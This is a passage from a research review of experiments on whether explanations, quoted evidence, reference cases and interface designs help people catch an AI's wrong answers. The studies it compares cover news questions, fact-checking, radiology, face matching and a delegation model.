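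| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33.0 |
| Language model's explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but over-reliance differed greatly. People accepted about 59% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 26% with the full article and 19% with the three paragraphs. They were about equally confident in their judgments with all three.

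The paragraphs saved 13 seconds per answer compared with the full article, and people found them less work. The explanations saved another eight seconds, presumably in part because people did less checking.

The experiment probably made the explanations look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers had asked the language model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants had good reason to trust what they thought was an independent check. But the model sometimes did not follow its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Participants presumably caught many of those errors, so they may have caught fewer than 41% when the model justified the wrong answer.

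For short facts, such as the location of a study, the three aids led to similar accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation, and their accuracy with the paragraphs was in between. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a list of threats to a species. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject such answers when they couldn't fully check them, which would explain why the paragraphs led people to reject more right answers.

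This becomes more of a problem when the AI is usually right. The model that answered the questions, GPT-OSS-20B, got all 15 right, so the researchers had to ask it to invent wrong answers. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. At the rates in the table, people with the paragraphs would catch about 40 of the errors, and people with the explanations about 20. But people with the paragraphs would also reject about 150 right answers, compared with about 18 for people with the explanations. Catching 20 more errors would be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least about seven times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

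In legal or medical work it might be, especially if rejecting an answer only means someone opens the document. A link from the paragraphs to the full article could also let people resolve their doubts instead of rejecting the answer. Participants with the paragraphs didn't have that option.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more forms of help on sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

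The AI checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this division of labour for images, and here it achieved complementary performance.

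The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the checker's output. The table shows how often individuals were right about the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
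| All of that, with confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. They raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.3%, the paper's figure for people without help, to 73.3%. The gain may have been larger, because the two figures in the first row imply an unaided accuracy closer to 67%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when they were right, but lowered accuracy enough when they were wrong to cancel the benefit.

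Quotations may still help when the AI's verdict is wrong because, unlike label-matched cases, they don't depend on that verdict. If the checker finds the right page and quotes the decisive sentence but misreads it, the user can still read it correctly.

The people without help could also search the web, so the quotations mostly saved people the work of finding evidence. This advantage disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain ones. People who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence, were now significantly less accurate than those who had no help.

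Practice may also explain about half of the improvement in the paper's best result. The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote of people who had the quotations, two points more than with people who had no help. But the people with quotations worked after the unaided group, and many could have gained experience in the meantime. With unaided people in the later round, the combined system reached 90.3%, about one point more than with the earlier unaided group.

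It is also unclear how much time the quotations saved. People in the first round, who worked on all the sentences without help, judged about 25 an hour. People who later had quotations judged about 15 an hour, but they worked only on the sentences that were harder for the AI.

### When written reasoning seemed to help

A study of radiologists seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported that a language model's step-by-step reasoning helped physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in its diagnoses. In the study, 101 radiologists each typed diagnoses for 20 cases, and every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's advice in a different form: a short standard answer, a list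 of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. But the step-by-step reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting GPT-4's mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw this reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the standard answer did so 25.0% of the time when the accompanying explanation was sound and 30.6% when it wasn't.

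Radiologists agreed with GPT-4's right answers more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (91% to 94% of the time) than when it gave the standard answer (81% to 90%). Similarly, in the experiment with news articles, explanations led people to accept nearly all the right answers. Written explanations also made lay people judging moles agree with the AI more often.

Part of the improvement came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could account for up to five of the seven points between the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three forms or wrong in all three. On those, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, but the effect of the reasoning was not significant. A separate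 analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning may have some benefit of its own.

The radiologists rejected wrong advice about 70% of the time, compared with 41% for the lay readers of news articles. The radiologists' training probably explains much of the difference, since they rejected wrong advice about as often when given the standard answer. They could also check the reasoning against the patient's description and images, which stayed on the screen. When GPT-4 wrote that a patient had masses in the liver, the radiologist could see whether the description mentioned them. The lay readers who got a language model's explanation had no article to compare it with.

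When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than with the other two forms. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. In the bird experiment, by contrast, people who saw images from five species accepted fewer wrong labels.

The mistakes may also have differed between formats. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the standard answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. In one case, a cancer had spread from the patient's eye, and the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, a wrong answer close enough to the truth to be easy to accept. Researchers would have to show the same wrong diagnosis in every format to isolate the effect of the format.

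## Do people carry out the check, and can an interface make them?

Putting reference cases on a screen doesn't ensure that anyone compares them. When Tschandl and colleagues showed people 28 similar images for each skin lesion, people enlarged few of the images, and fewer as the test went on.

Most research on what makes people check an AI's answer used kinds of help other than reference cases, in tasks with mazes, meals, pairs of faces and written questions. Its findings apply to reference cases only by analogy. The exceptions in this section are one comparison on hotel reviews and a few results from earlier experiments with similar cases.

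### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is largely a choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake, so they expect people to verify when verifying is much easier than doing the task and a right answer is worth the trouble.

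This could explain why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. When a question is about a passage of text, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to check. Some displays of similar cases have the same problem. Comparing a loan application with three others takes more reading than judging it alone, and the 28 skin images roughly tripled the time people took per lesion.

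Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations that were easy to follow or that came with hard mazes.

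By this account, reference cases should work best as a few images that a person can compare at a glance. They should also help most when the decision is hard to make unaided, but the analogy with mazes is weaker here. A bigger maze takes longer to solve, but tracing a path through it stays fairly easy. When a decision about an image is harder, the comparison is often harder too, as it was when people had to tell an Eskimo dog from malamutes.

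The benefit of written hints similarly depends on effort. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave online participants hard questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They were 38.3% accurate, compared with 28.4% for people without hints and 37.7% for the AI alone.

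The hints raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's answer was right. On questions where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The AI was wrong on most of the questions, so if the smaller gain is real, it accounts for about a third of the overall improvement.

The researchers read through individual answers and found that hints helped most when they made verification easier, for instance by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to copy the hint. They also favored the first suggestion even when the second was right, so displays that put several candidate labels side by side may have the same problem. These observations come from reading examples, since the study didn't directly vary how much effort checking took.

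### A model of delegation and verification

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe mathematically how a rational worker would decide how much to check. The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's output. The choice depends on

- p_w and p_a, the accuracy of the worker and of the AI,
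- φ(s), the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches with effort s,
- C_w, the cost to the worker of doing the task, and
- C_v(s), the cost of checking.

A worker who catches an error redoes the task from scratch. The final answer is then right with probability

(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w]

The part in square brackets is the earlier formula for joint accuracy J, assuming the person never rejects a right answer. Under that assumption, checking can't lower accuracy. In the experiments with bird photographs, people rejected right labels often enough to cancel the benefit of catching errors, so the model overstates how much checks help.

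The worker weighs the value of being right against the effort. For a given amount of checking, the gain from delegating is proportional to how often the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. The worker therefore does the task alone, delegates and checks, or delegates without checking. The main result is that workers with almost the same abilities can work in different ways.

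In an example that uses the settings from the paper's own illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a right answer is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one. A worker who delegates without checking therefore loses 1.4 units on average (10% of 14) but saves the effort of doing the task. Suppose two workers are both poor at checking, and neither is biased or mistaken about the AI. If the task takes the first worker 1.3 units of effort, that worker does it alone and is right 75% of the time. If it takes the second 1.5 units, that worker delegates without checking and is right 65% of the time. The second worker gains 0.1 units by delegating, but the employer, who values a right answer more, loses about 2.2.

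A worker who has delegated starts checking only if

(1 − p_a) × (V p_w − C_w) × φ′(0) > C_v′(0)

where V is the extra value of a right answer, φ′(0) is the share of errors caught per unit of effort when the worker first starts to check, and C_v′(0) is the cost of that effort. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, the left side falls to a seventh of its former value. A worker who sensibly checked the weaker AI may therefore sensibly stop checking the stronger one.

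Good reference cases would raise φ, because people would catch more errors with the same effort. This usually helps, but Huang and colleagues show that it can lower accuracy. With the same settings, a worker who can do the task for 1 unit of effort will do it alone if checking is difficult. If checking gets slightly easier, the worker delegates to the AI instead and catches only about 35% of its errors, and accuracy falls from 75% to 74%.

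Huang and colleagues used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without an AI to show how real data could supply the model's numbers. They analyzed one clinician's readings of 38 cases, counting a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's output, while the AI got 14. From this they estimated that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better reading the X-rays alone.

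That estimate rests on a single case, because the clinician with AI scored only one case higher than the AI. Huang and colleagues had also removed the cases where the clinician overruled a correct AI, something the model doesn't allow for. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and checking looks quicker in the model only because the researchers subtracted a large allowance for entering answers. They describe the exercise as an illustration and not a test, so the model's predictions still need testing.

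### Deciding first, asking for help and waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, see over-reliance more as a habit. In their view, people form a general rule about when to follow the AI and rarely think through each recommendation. If so, making the check easier may not be enough, and the interface may need to interrupt the habit with what they call "cognitive forcing functions".

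An experiment with 199 online participants tested three versions of an interface. Each person saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. In one version, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

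Taken together, the three versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, but they didn't eliminate over-reliance. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed the AI less even when it was right. The main comparison combines the three versions, so it doesn't show which of them works.

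A forced pause also takes time. Thirty seconds would add about 12% to the average time spent reading an eye scan in Rumberger and colleagues' study, but people judged a skin lesion unaided in under six seconds, so the same pause would be more than five times as long as the task. A pause doesn't give people new evidence, so someone who doesn't know what a collapsed lung looks like gains little from it unless they have something useful to study in the meantime.

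The best evidence on deciding first with reference cases is the experiment with skin photographs, where it made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

### Three experiments on matching faces

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. None of the ways of delaying or withholding the AI's help significantly changed overall accuracy compared with showing it at once.

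In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could ask for it on the other half. They asked only 27% of the time. They were more likely to follow the answer when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed good advice. On pairs the AI got right, their odds of a correct decision were 28% lower than when the answer appeared automatically.

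In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and on half of the pairs they could also ask how similar the AI rated the two faces. This is closer to a reference case, because the rating is extra information for judging an answer people can already see. People asked for the rating on 12% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious but still didn't check most of the wrong answers. Those who asked followed the AI less often even when it was right, so they made more mistakes on those pairs.

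If people used reference cases the same way, those who pressed a button to see them would mostly be users who already doubted the answer. Users who confidently accepted a wrong label would rarely press it. But a similarity rating is only a number, and users might find a picture more informative or be more tempted to open it.

The third experiment, with 86 people, tested Xu and colleagues' proposal, made for similar skin images, to show help only when the person and the AI disagree. People made a decision, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then decided again. The table shows how often they were right. Most of its figures are calculated from the published shares of each kind of decision.

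| Decision | AI right | AI wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI's answer shown from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| First decision, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Final decision, with advice only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

Showing advice only after a disagreement worked better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues attributed the worse result to shared mistakes. On about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, the person made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and nobody reconsidered.

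Shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because people's first decisions on these pairs were slightly more accurate than decisions made while seeing the AI's answer. The final decisions were worse because people also gave up a correct answer on another 12% of these pairs after the AI contradicted them. Reference cases might help them keep those answers.

The AI made few errors, so the results for its wrong answers are uncertain. The article also gives no decision times, so it doesn't show whether asking for help or deciding twice slowed people down.

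Another approach is to ask the user something that the AI's answer doesn't reveal. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying the AI from tasks that require examining the evidence. A doctor can answer "Is this a pneumothorax?" by copying the AI. An interface could show the doctor the edge of a collapsed lung on four reference films, then ask the doctor to mark such an edge on the patient's film. A doctor who can't find one has a reason to doubt the AI's label. This use of the theory is untested, because the theory concerns what people learn from checking and Trattner supports it only with simulations.

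### Keeping the two judgments independent

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by not asking anyone to check the AI. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

They tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, each between two options, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They combined the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI, and ran no new experiments. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons.

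The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements. The table shows how often each one reached the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own. This helped when the AI was wrong, but when the two disagreed, the AI was right more often than it was wrong (21% of all cases, against 13%). After weighting for how often each occurred, people who saw the AI's answer settled about 52% of disagreements correctly, while a second person settled about 62% correctly.

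These figures suggest a target for reference cases. On tasks like these, people who see the cases would have to settle more than 62% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. If they still resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, they would need to accept correct advice about 51% of the time instead of 34%. Reference cases could therefore reach the target just by helping people recognize when the AI is right, as the four confirmed X-rays may have done to some extent for physicians.

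The only direct comparison with reference cases uses Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. The independent procedure was about one point less accurate than showing people the AI's label with two similar reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was about 14 points more accurate than showing the similar reviews without the label. But people could barely tell real reviews from fake ones, so the second person's vote was close to random. Simply accepting the AI's label would have been far more accurate than any of these methods.

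The independent procedure should beat a check with examples when people are fairly accurate alone and the examples don't help them much with disagreements. It also works better with a skilled tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues found that the least accurate people gained 17 points over getting AI advice when one of the most accurate people broke the tie, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could have junior doctors read every film and ask a senior doctor only about the disputed ones.

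The procedure is less suitable when the AI is often wrong. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. It also can't catch errors that the first person and the AI share, which occurred in about 10% of all cases. Reference cases can sometimes expose such errors, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies.

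The procedure is also harder to apply to tasks with many labels. A second doctor choosing among 14 options for a chest X-ray might name a third diagnosis, and the procedure has no rule for that.

The two methods also differ in the time and people they need. In the datasets, 20% to 49% of cases needed a second person. If that person takes as long as the first, a second reading of 20% of cases adds about as much working time as a check that makes every reading 20% longer. The retrieval tool in Haubold and colleagues' study made readings 22% longer. A check that takes only a few seconds would add less time, and a check doesn't require a second qualified person to be available.

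A designer could also combine the two methods by giving the tiebreaker reference cases for both disputed labels, without revealing which label came from the AI. The tiebreaker would then have to compare the cases, because there would be no identifiable AI answer to copy. Berger and colleagues' datasets can't show whether this would work, since their tiebreakers saw no cases.
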